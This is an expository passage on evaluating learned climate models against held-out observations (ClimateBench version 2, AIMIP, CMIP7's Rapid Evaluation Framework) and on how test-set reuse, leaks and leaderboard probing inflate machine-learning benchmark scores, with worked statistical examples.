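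Learned models are exempt from tests that depend on quantities they don't produce, such as wind. Physics-based models rarely need this exemption, but without it a model that predicts only surface temperature and rainfall could never enter the benchmark. The drawback is that a model with fewer outputs faces fewer physical checks. The published scorecard has to list which tests applied, and readers need that list to compare two models fairly.

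### Scoring the years since 2015

Watson-Parris and colleagues reserve all observations from 2015 onwards for scoring. The historical simulations in CMIP6 end in 2014, and learned models may train only on data up to that year. Nearly a third of all warming to date has occurred since then, and those years are the best observed on record.

Each entry needs at least three runs, and ideally ten. The score measures how well the spread of runs fits the value observed each year, because individual runs are not expected to produce El Niños in the right years. The main scores use each run's departures from its own 1985–2014 average, so a model that is always 1 °C too cold is not penalised if it warms by the right amount.

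The score is the fair version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which WeatherBench 2 also uses. It measures spread only between different runs, so it doesn't penalise ensembles for being small. The standard version also counts each run's distance from itself, which is always zero. With three runs, three of the nine pairs match a run with itself, so the credit for spread is a third too small.

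Suppose a model is perfect, meaning that its runs and the real climate are equally likely to take any given course, and that two such courses differ by 0.20 °C on average. The fair CRPS is the average distance between the runs and the observation, minus half the average distance between runs. Its expected value here is 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 °C for any number of runs. The standard CRPS would average 0.133 °C with three runs and 0.11 °C with ten, so the same model would seem to improve just because it was run more often.

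The fair CRPS then becomes a skill score, with the median fair CRPS of the CMIP6 models as the reference. A CMIP6 model is left out of the median when it is being scored. Pooling all the CMIP6 runs into one large ensemble would have made the reference much easier to beat. Climate models differ, so the pooled ensemble would be far too spread out, and almost any entry centred on the observations would score better.

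### What the example scorecard shows

For the global average temperature near the surface, the example scores differ widely. The baseline figures in this table are ranges over three closely related measures of surface temperature:

| Forecast | Skill | Error relative to the median CMIP6 model |
|---|---|---|
| Best CMIP6 model | +0.7 | 0.3 times |
| Pattern scaling | +0.3 to +0.4 | 0.6 to 0.7 times |
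| Median CMIP6 model | 0 | 1 |
| Climatology (no further warming) | −1.5 to −1.8 | 2.5 to 2.8 times |
| Worst CMIP6 model | −2.6 | 3.6 times |

The worst climate model did worse than a forecast of no further warming. CanESM5, UKESM1-0-LL and KACE-1-0-G all warmed too fast. But the temperature scores use only the eight years to 2022, and the unusually warm years that followed might improve the ranking of fast-warming models.

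Pattern scaling did better than the median climate model. The version used here multiplies an average warming pattern from CMIP6 by the global temperature from a simple energy-balance calculation fitted to observations up to 2014. The pattern hardly matters for a global average, so the result mostly reflects the simple calculation. A new learned model with a skill of +0.3 would beat most climate models but would not improve on that calculation. Watson-Parris and colleagues avoid the weakness of their first benchmark by giving pattern scaling no information about the test period's temperature.

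The models differ little in their skill at projecting rainfall. Their scores are typically only 0.09 above or below zero, because observed global rainfall varies more from year to year than the models' runs do. For the net energy entering the planet, the typical distance from zero is 0.13, yet every model underestimates the increase observed over 2015–2024 by about half. This shared fault doesn't show in the scores because the reference is the median model, so a model with the same fault as all the others scores about zero.

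Watson-Parris and colleagues refuse to combine the scores into one rank, because a model can be good at temperature and poor at rainfall. Their results support this. NorESM2-LM scores best on how global averages have changed since 2015, while NorESM2-MM and CESM2 score best on a second set of scores for regional patterns, which includes a model's constant biases. However, the example scorecard lists the models in order of average score, and many readers will treat that order as a ranking.

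The scores also reflect some errors caused by missing input data rather than by the models. The simulations leave out the 2020 cut in the sulphur content of ships' fuel and the water vapour that the Hunga Tonga eruption put into the stratosphere in 2022. If either affected the observed climate, its omission worsens a physics-based model's score. CMIP7's input data will include both.

### How much one decade reveals about 2050

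A model can match past warming for the wrong reasons because greenhouse gases warm the planet while aerosols cool it. Suppose models A and B both warm by 0.9 °C up to 2014. In A, greenhouse gases add 1.8 °C and aerosols remove 0.9 °C. In B, greenhouse gases add 1.2 °C and aerosols remove 0.3 °C. If the greenhouse warming then grows by a fifth and the aerosol cooling stays the same, A warms by another 0.36 °C and B by 0.24 °C. A decade of later observations can therefore help tell the models apart.

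Watson-Parris and colleagues used an idealised experiment to test how much additional years of temperature data narrow projections. They used a simple climate model, FaIR, with unknown climate sensitivity and aerosol effect strength. A run of NorESM2 took the place of the real climate. Given that run's global temperatures up to 2014, the plausible values for warming by 2050 spanned almost 1 °C. Adding the years 2015–2025 cut the variance by 42–54%, depending on which of three NorESM2 runs they used, and moved the centre of the estimates to the warming that emissions cause in NorESM2.

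Because variance is a squared quantity, cutting it by about half narrows the range of plausible values by only 24% to 32%. Nearly all the information came from how warm the decade was on average. The trend within the decade was too noisy to help.

The real gain is probably smaller. The experiment had only two unknowns and one simulated climate. It also treated related pieces of evidence as independent, which Watson-Parris and colleagues say probably overstates the effect modestly. The experiment covered only global temperature, and regional rainfall will be harder to constrain.

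More importantly, the experiment shows that one number, the average warming since 2014, narrows the plausible range for 2050, but not that the skill scores identify the best models for that year. That number can't reliably rank models, because there is only one observed value of it. Watson-Parris and colleagues call the link between the scores and accuracy in 2050 a working hypothesis, which they expect to test as observations accumulate.

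### Ice ages and simulated futures

A model could do well on the past decade and still fail in a climate unlike today's. Watson-Parris and colleagues therefore added tests on such climates. The required test uses the Last Glacial Maximum, about 21,000 years ago, when the world was roughly 5 to 7 °C colder and the air contained about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide. A model that responds too strongly to carbon dioxide simulates a colder climate for this period than is consistent with evidence from sediments and pollen.

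Two warmer periods are optional. In the Mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago, changes in the Earth's orbit brought much more rain to the Sahara. To pass, a model must produce at least 0.5 mm a day more summer rain over North Africa than in pre-industrial times. Successive generations of climate models have underestimated this increase. The other period, the Last Interglacial, 127,000 years ago, was slightly warmer than pre-industrial times. Estimates of all these climates are much less certain than modern measurements, so they are more useful for finding large errors than for distinguishing between good models.

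Researchers can also score learned models with a perfect-model test, in which an existing climate model stands in for the real world. The learned model trains on the climate model's simulated history and must predict its future under a medium-emission scenario. Researchers can check the prediction immediately because the simulated future already exists. The learned model is given no future simulations from the climate model it is tested on, whereas emulators in the first ClimateBench could interpolate between low- and high-emission futures.

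The data come from three climate models with very different sensitivities: 2.3 °C for GISS ModelE2, 3.6 °C for MPI-ESM and 5.2 °C for CESM2. Watson-Parris and colleagues point out that a learned model is much less likely to succeed by chance on all three than on one, yet they require only the test on CESM2. A learned model that always exaggerates future warming might do well on CESM2, the most sensitive, and badly on GISS ModelE2. Developers who want readers to trust their results should report all three tests.

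### How secure is the held-out decade?

The rules forbid three kinds of data from influencing a model: observations from 2015 onwards (including any reanalysis that uses them), the simulated futures in the perfect-model test, and the evidence about past climates. Each entry comes with a model card, in which the developers list their training data and declare that they followed the rules. Entries trained on post-2014 observations appear separately as "non-conforming". CMIP7 models tuned to recent observations will get an asterisk.

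The organisers rely on these declarations because the observations since 2015 and the scoring code are both public. A developer could train only on earlier data, score ten versions of a model and submit the best one. That would break the rule against letting the test data influence development, but the model card would not show this unless the developer admitted it. The developers of DLESyM, an AIMIP model, did disclose that they trained it on data up to June 2016, which includes a year and a half of AIMIP's ten-year test period.

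Another weakness of the perfect-model test is that an emulator may train on the simulated futures of climate models other than the three test models. Physics-based models often share components, so training on a model closely related to a test model could reveal part of the future the emulator is meant to predict.

The best protection against tuning is to score models on observations made after their release. Watson-Parris and colleagues plan to update the observations every year, and nobody can have tuned a model released in 2026 to the climate of 2028. They argue that the benchmark will therefore get stronger with age, while most benchmarks get weaker. This is right in principle, but the improvement will be slow because each year adds one value to each annual series. In the AI Weather Quest, by comparison, a new set of outcomes arrives every week.

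### AIMIP: learned atmospheres over the observed ocean

Henn and colleagues hold out almost the same years in AIMIP but set an easier problem. The eight learned models receive observed sea temperatures for the whole period, including 2015–2024. Much of the warming is therefore an input, and the models only have to predict how the air responds. They also receive no carbon dioxide data, so as submitted they could not simulate ClimateBench's test with quadrupled carbon dioxide.

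Some learned models still failed to reproduce the observed warming. Over 1981–2014, land warmed by 0.96 °C in ERA5. Baxter and colleagues found that most runs of physics-based models given observed sea temperatures produced 0.63 to 1.06 °C of warming, while the learned models ranged from −0.28 to 1.18 °C. In the test decade, ACE2.1, cBottle and MD-1.5 underestimated land temperatures by 0.85 to 1.1 °C. cBottle had followed the observed warming fairly well during its training years, so scoring it on those years alone would not have revealed the problem.

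The same three models also failed when Henn and colleagues made the oceans uniformly warmer by 2 or 4 °C. All three predicted that much of the land would cool, which is physically implausible. NeuralGCM and DLESyM, which had captured the warming of the test decade, behaved much like a conventional climate model. This is some of the best available evidence that testing on a held-out decade can identify models that will fail in a warmer climate. But it comes from only eight models, and the test missed the two ArchesWeather models, which captured the recent warming but failed to warm the land more than the sea when the oceans were made warmer.

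A model can also get the test decade right for the wrong reason. Baxter and colleagues examined an earlier version of ACE2 that does receive carbon dioxide data. It reproduced the warming over land, but when they held carbon dioxide constant and let the oceans warm as observed, the land warming disappeared. In a similar experiment with physics-based models, about two-thirds of the land warming remains, because warmer oceans heat the land. Carbon dioxide kept rising after 2015, so a model with this fault could pass a test on those years. Researchers need experiments that change one cause at a time to detect the fault.

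The spread between runs needs checking as well, since users rely on it to judge risk. Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles*, compared AIMIP with five physics-based models. The table gives the variance of monthly land temperature, in °C squared, after removing each model's average bias:

| Models | Between runs of one model | Between models |
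|---|---|---|
| Five physics-based models | 2.84 | 2.18 |
| Five learned models | 2.37 | 0.73 |
| The same five, with oceans 2 °C warmer | 2.60 | 1.42 |
| cBottle and MD-1.5 | 0.91 | n/a |

Runs of the same learned model differ too little, especially for cBottle and MD-1.5, which both generate output by diffusion (turning random noise into a weather map step by step). The fair CRPS would penalise such narrow ensembles. The physics-based models, taken together, are too spread out compared with ERA5, and by this measure their error is larger than that of the learned models.

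The close agreement between learned models is no reason for confidence in them. Landsberg and colleagues attribute it to training on the same record, from which all the models learned nearly the same seasonal cycle. The models' disagreement roughly doubles when the oceans are 2 °C warmer, although the model ACE2.1 behaves particularly oddly in those conditions. Baxter and colleagues found that learned models disagree two to six times as much as physics-based models about trends in temperature and humidity over several decades, which the seasonal cycle does not affect.

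### Faster checks for CMIP7

CMIP has taken a less ambitious approach with its Rapid Evaluation Framework, which automatically compares climate models with observations. Modelling centres have usually evaluated their own models, with different methods and often too late for the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Hoffman, Hassler and colleagues (2026) describe the new system in *Rapid Evaluation Framework for the CMIP7 Assessment Fast Track*. When a centre publishes simulations in the shared archive, the software checks the file descriptions, calculates a standard set of comparisons and posts the results on a public website. The comparisons cover the atmosphere, the ocean and sea ice, land and land ice, the Earth system as a whole, and effects on people. Centres can also run the software privately while developing a model.

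The framework doesn't rank models, and CMIP warns users not to use the results to label models "good" or "bad". The first version appeared in October 2025 with results for CMIP6, and a version ready for CMIP7 followed in March 2026. CMIP7 results are due to appear as centres publish their simulations. CMIP wants results from at least three models from three centres before anyone draws conclusions about the new generation, and a warning that results are preliminary will stay until there are more than 20 models and more than 20 centres.

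These comparisons will help centres find errors sooner, but they provide less evidence about projections than ClimateBench is designed to provide. The framework has no reserved test period, so developers may have tuned a model to the observations used to evaluate it. Hoffman and colleagues also caution that observations of different quantities can cover different years, which users need to consider when comparing results.

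## How much does repeated use of one test set inflate scores?

Repeated use of a large test set seems to inflate scores only slightly. When researchers rebuilt two image benchmarks, models ranked in almost the same order on the new images, despite years of tuning against the originals. In the ClimSim competition, a typical team's R² was about 0.002 lower on test data that stayed hidden until the end. The risk is greater when a test set is small or its examples are strongly correlated, as is common in Earth science.

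Adaptive overfitting and leakage can both make a test score too high. Researchers overfit adaptively when they pick the best of many models by test score or use each score to decide what to try next. One form of leakage is the presence of test data in a model's pretraining data.

### Picking the best of many models

Suppose 100 land-cover models each have a true accuracy of 90%, and a benchmark scores them on 1,000 independent patches. Their scores will differ by chance, with a standard error of

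√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) = 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points

The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The best score will therefore be about 92.4%, which is 2.4 points too high, even without any tuning. A user who adopts the top-scoring model will expect it to be better than the other 99, although it is only as good as they are.

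With 1,000 models instead of 100, the excess grows only to 3.1 points. The size of the test set matters much more. If correlation between patches leaves an effective sample size of 100, the standard error is 3 points and the best of 100 models scores about 7.5 points too high. (The real excess would be slightly smaller, because no model can score above 100%.)

Similar models reduce the excess because they tend to fail on the same patches. An unusually easy test set raises all their scores together, which doesn't help any one of them to win. If the models' chance errors have a correlation of ρ with each other, the excess of the best one over the average score is roughly

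excess = 2.5 × standard error × √(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.75, the excess falls from 2.4 points to 1.2. It also shrinks if one model is much better than the rest, because that model would score highest even without luck.

Comparisons between groups of different sizes are unfair for the same reason. For example, Kallenberg, Saxena and colleagues compared up to 16 machine-learning models of crop yield with three baselines. If all the models were equally good and their errors independent, the best of 16 would look 1.8 standard errors better than it is, and the best of three only 0.8.

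### Tuning in response to test scores

Statisticians can limit the error for models that nobody adapted to the test set. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard result for k such models and n independent test examples:

probability that any score is off by more than ε ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n)

With 1,000 examples, there is at least a 95% probability that the scores of 100 models are all within 6.4 points of their true values. For 10,000 models, the margin is 8.0 points. The margin grows with √(log k / n), where k is the number of models and n is the number of examples, so a benchmark can score very many fixed models before its results become much less reliable. These margins are wider than the 2.4 points above because they cover every model at once and hold in the worst case.

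The formula no longer applies when a developer uses earlier scores to design the next model. Blum and Hardt demonstrate this with an attack on a contest that has yes-or-no labels:

1. Submit many lists of random guesses.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each test example, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

Each kept list agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. By a rough calculation, with 4,000 test labels and 1,000 random lists, the final public score would be about 61%, compared with about 52.6% for the best single list. The vote's true accuracy is still 50%. Blum and Hardt confirmed this by scoring such a submission on 8,000 labels not used in the attack.

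The error from this attack grows in proportion to √(k/n), so going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies it by ten. The margin for fixed models grows by less than a factor of two over the same range. Honest developers do a milder version of the attack when they combine the models that scored best on a public leaderboard, though they don't submit random guesses.

### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

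Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, shows a contestant a new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin. Suppose the margin is one percentage point and the contestant's best score is 80%. They still see 80% whether their next submission scores 70% or 80.6%. If it scores 81.4%, they see a new score, rounded to 81%. Random guesses soon stop beating the best score by the margin, so the contestant can't tell which to keep.

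The method works because a score can rise by a full point at most 100 times, however many submissions the contestant makes. The error therefore grows very slowly with the number of submissions, in proportion to

[log(kn) / n]^(1/3)

The guarantee is weak for small test sets. With 100 submissions, this expression comes to 0.23, or 23 percentage points, for 1,000 examples and is still 2.6 points for a million. These figures leave out a constant factor, and actual errors are usually much smaller.

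A second version sets the margin automatically, at one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. If one is right and the other wrong on 60 of 1,000 patches, the margin is about 0.8 points. If this happens on 200 patches, the margin is about 1.4 points. A submission that makes nearly the same errors as the previous best therefore needs a smaller gain to count as an improvement.

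Blum and Hardt tried this version on 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest about photo quality. It produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own system, but the contest had little overfitting, so this mainly shows that the Ladder does no harm. After correcting for multiple tests, only two of the next nine submissions differed significantly from the leader.

*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) later reported a flaw that causes severe overfitting when the test sample is small. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy also grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds, so if a contestant has ten accounts, the organiser needs about ten times as many examples.

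Also in 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout, which compares a model's training and test scores. If the two are close, the researcher sees only the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the test set. If they differ by more than a threshold, the researcher sees the test score with random noise added. The organiser can release only a fixed number of these noisy scores before needing new data.

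### Why reuse did less harm than expected

The theory describes the worst case. To see what happened in practice, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Researchers had tuned models against both original test sets for almost a decade. The team followed the original steps for collecting and labelling images as closely as they could, then scored old and new models on 10,000 new ImageNet images and 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images.

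| Model | Benchmark | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment PyramidNet | CIFAR-10 | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1 | 1 |
| VGG-15 | CIFAR-10 | 93.0 | 84.9 | 27 | 27 |
| Random features | CIFAR-10 | 85.6 | 73.1 | 31 | 31 |
| PNASNet | ImageNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | ImageNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

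Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. This looks like overfitting, but the pattern across models points to another cause. If later models had gained mainly by adapting to the old test images, their lead over earlier models should have shrunk on the new ones. It grew instead. For CIFAR-10, the relation was

new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

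A rise from 93% to 98% on the old images therefore corresponds to a rise from about 84.5% to 92.9% on the new ones. On ImageNet, each point gained on the old images corresponded to a gain of 1.1 points on the new ones.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates for the new ImageNet test set, the models almost exactly matched their original accuracy. Their evidence rules out overfitting as the source of most of the progress, but it can't exclude a small inflation of scores shared by all the models. The ranking of models with similar scores was also less reliable. For example, PNASNet and NASNet swapped places.

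Also in 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues examined more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, where contestants see their scores on a public part of the test set but a private part decides the final ranking. They compared scores on the two parts and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Repeated use of one test set does inflate scores in some contests. In a contest to detect the Higgs boson in simulated particle collisions, the team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that this team had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on past Kaggle contests, uses the private leaderboards because some human entries had overfitted the public ones.

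### When the test set is one year or 40 sites

The reassuring evidence about reusing test sets comes mostly from sets with thousands of fairly independent examples. An Earth-science test set may be very large on disk but contain only one year, one emission scenario or 40 measurement sites.

Suppose a flux model's score varies between sites with a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard error of its average score over 40 independent sites is then 0.20/√40 = 0.032. If researchers test 20 equally good models on those sites, and the models' chance errors have a correlation of 0.75, the highest-scoring one will score about 0.03 too high. This could reorder nearly tied models, such as the leading ones in FLUXtrapolation, but it wouldn't make a useless model look good.

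A benchmark for search engines had a similarly small test set. *MS MARCO* (2021) compared systems on 5,793 public queries and then on 45 private ones. The system that led on the public queries had an expected rank of third or fourth on the private ones, depending on the metric, and its rank was much less certain. The drop may be due to overfitting, or to rivals that may have trained on additional labels of the kind used in the private test, but 45 queries were too few to tell which.

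When a test set covers a single year or scenario, all models are also tested on the same random events. A developer who keeps the emulator that scores best on ClimateBench may be selecting one that happens to match the internal variability left in the benchmark's test data.

Overfitting can't explain the main result for global weather forecasts, because the gains on WeatherBench were large and AI ensembles also did well in a different year and at independent weather stations. The ranking of two models that differ by 1% on the public 2020 test is much less certain.

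Rebuilding a test set is harder for Earth data than for photographs. Recht and colleagues could draw more images from the same source and a similar period, but the weather of a given year happens only once. A test set from another year has different weather, and one from another region has different plants and soils, so a lower score may reflect a harder task. The revised BigEarthNet can't serve as a rebuilt test set because its labels and split also changed. A useful experiment would keep the labelling procedure, sample new places within the same regions, and run the old models unchanged. Researchers could then check whether the top-scoring models' lead shrinks.

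### Public and private scores in ClimSim

The ClimSim competition allows a direct check because contestants saw their scores on 20% of the test set during the contest, and the other 80% decided the final ranking. The test set had 625,000 rows, according to pao (2024), in *Kaggle LEAP Competition Solution解説&振り返り*, a presentation by a member of the third-placed team.

*leap silver medal solution* reports that the team's best single model had an R² of 0.751 on the public part and 0.744 on the private part. *Standings LEAP* (2024), on the website clist.by, suggests that most gaps were smaller. It lists a score change for each team, which appears to be the private score minus the public one. Among 23 teams with ordinary scores, ranked between 22nd and 619th, 21 scores fell, the median change was −0.002, and the largest drop was 0.013.

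Most teams' scores fell by a similar small amount, which suggests that the private rows were slightly harder. But the eight teams in the top 100 lost 0.005 on average, and the other 15 lost about 0.0015. The larger drop could reflect mild overfitting by teams that worked harder on their public scores, or stronger models may have depended more on outputs that were harder to predict in the private part. Eight teams are too few to decide between these explanations.

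Even if overfitting caused the whole loss, it would be small compared with the difference between a team scoring 0.78 and one scoring 0.66. It could still affect the ranking. Three teams with final scores of about 0.68 moved 72 to 79 places, although their scores changed by only 0.002.

A private test set does not protect against tricks that suit the metric, such as the rule for stratospheric cloud that Lin and colleagues describe. These tricks work equally well on public and private rows.

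### The ClimSim leak

The ClimSim organisers wanted each prediction to use only the conditions in one column at one moment. According to pao, contestants discovered that they could recover the place and time of each row from the data. This leak meant they could have used information from neighbouring columns or other moments. The organisers replaced the test data and extended the contest by two weeks.

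Shortly before the new deadline, contestants found a second way to recover places and times. The organisers did not extend the contest again, but said they would disqualify any leading solution that used the leak. In pao's view, probably no team used it in its final entry, but the organisers checked only entries in line for a prize. Some teams used their names to say that they had not used the leak. For example, clist.by lists one whose name includes the words "no leak, no location/ts".

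 The 13th-placed entry, described by leroybird, in *LEAP-ClimSim*, had earlier used data from neighbouring cells, but dropped them to comply with the updated rules.

Part of the problem was that the organisers stated their intention but did not make it an explicit rule until near the end, so teams interpreted it differently. Comparing public and private scores could not have revealed the leak, because the leak would have raised both.

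Other contests with satellite data have had cruder leaks. In *Data Leakage in Test set* (2024), a contestant describes reaching a perfect score in a contest to map plastic-covered farmland because the order of the test rows revealed their classes. The contestant estimated that a model could reach only about 0.989 without the leak, since some labels were wrong and clouds had spoiled some images. *High Alert* (June 2026) reported about 19 perfect scores after a leak in a contest to identify fish ponds. A leak that adds only two points may go unnoticed because it doesn't produce such suspicious scores.

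### Probing a leaderboard for bias

A contest on solar radiation in Africa provides more direct evidence of tuning to test scores. Contestants had to fill in missing months in the records of weather stations whose sensors drift. Zindi's *TAHMO Incoming Solar Radiation Prediction Challenge* (2026) allowed 10 submissions a day and 100 in total, and split the test data equally into public and private parts. Half of the score was the RMSE and half was the absolute average bias.

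With such a metric, contestants can easily use leaderboard feedback to improve their scores. Suppose a model's predictions are 10 W/m² too low on average and its other errors have a standard deviation of 50 W/m². Its RMSE is √(10² + 50²) = 51.0, so its score is (10 + 51.0)/2 = 30.5, where lower is better. If the contestant adds 10 W/m² to every prediction, the score improves to 25.0. Two submissions are enough to discover this, and the model is no better at predicting how sunlight varies.

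If the public and private parts of the test set come from the same stations and months, the correction will improve both scores. The predictions for those months do get better, but the method doesn't work for stations without a leaderboard, which is where people would need the model.

The TAHMO Incoming Solar Radiation Prediction Challenge received 16,860 submissions from 838 participants. AJoel (2026) reports in *Winners of the TAHMO Incoming Solar Radiation Prediction Challenge are in!* that several entries owed a meaningful part of their public score to repeated feedback from the leaderboard. The organisers took this into account in the final ranking, along with a review of the code, but did not publish how many points the feedback added.

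One contestant objected in *A reflection on leaderboard probing and final evaluation* (2026) that the rules had not explicitly forbidden the practice and that contestants had discussed it openly. This is a reasonable complaint about fairness, but it doesn't make the scores a better estimate of how the models would perform elsewhere.

### Test locations in the pretraining data

A foundation model's pretraining data may include a benchmark's test images. The risk is clearest when both come from the same collection. For example, Scale-MAE was pretrained on Functional Map of the World, and FMoW-WILDS draws its images from that collection. Anyone who tests such a model on FMoW-WILDS has to check which of the benchmark's images were also used in pretraining.

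Removing identical images isn't enough for satellite data, because a forest or a city usually looks much the same a year later. Developers would have to exclude the test locations at every date, and perhaps a buffer around them.

The overlap is more serious if pretraining included the test labels, because the score is then no longer out-of-sample. If pretraining included only the test images, the model may have learned what the landscape looks like without learning the labels. This can be legitimate, since satellites photograph the whole world and users can pretrain on images of the region they want to map. In that case, developers should state that the score measures performance in a region where the model has seen images but no labels.

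We can't use the drop in scores from the random to the African test set in *MMEarth-Bench* to measure how many points a satellite model gains from having the test locations in its pretraining data. Global pretraining images may include African tiles too, and the two test sets also differ in climate, soils and distance from the training labels. A cleaner experiment would be to pretrain the same model twice, once with the test locations and once with equally varied replacements, and then fine-tune both versions on the same labels. Without such a comparison, we can't tell how large the gain is.

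### Which defences work

| Defence | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden test labels | Training directly on the answers | Feedback through scores, and answers available elsewhere |
| Limit on submissions | Long searches by one account | Multiple accounts, and short probes for bias |
| Separate private test set | Tuning to chance features of the public set | Leaks and metric tricks that affect both sets |
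| New test data | Tuning to old outcomes | Differences in difficulty between old and new data |
| Forecasts made in advance | Any use of the outcome | Luck, when there are few independent outcomes |

Hiding the test labels protects Earth data less well than it protects photographs, because anyone who knows the place and date of a sample can look up the past weather in a reanalysis. Organisers therefore have to hide the place and date too, and contestants in the ClimSim competition recovered them twice.

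A limit of 100 submissions prevents a contestant from running the voting attack at full strength, but it does little to stop someone who can find a bias with two submissions. A private test set is a stronger defence, provided that contestants must choose their final entries before seeing their scores on it. In the solar contest, each contestant could choose two entries. The winner's private score is still slightly too high because it is the best of hundreds. Organisers could correct this by scoring the winner again on data not used in the ranking.

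New data are most useful when organisers also rescore the old models on them. If every model does worse, the new year or region is probably harder, but if only the recent leaders do worse, overfitting is more likely. The yearly additions to ClimateBench version 2's reserved decade will allow such checks, though slowly.

Forecasts made in advance, as in the AI Weather Quest, protect best against inflated scores, but luck can still affect which team wins. A 13-week period contains few independent outcomes, and ranking each team by its best model adds another chance to be lucky. MicroDuet's lead in two successive periods is much better evidence of skill than a lead in either one alone, because luck in the first period would not have helped it in the second.
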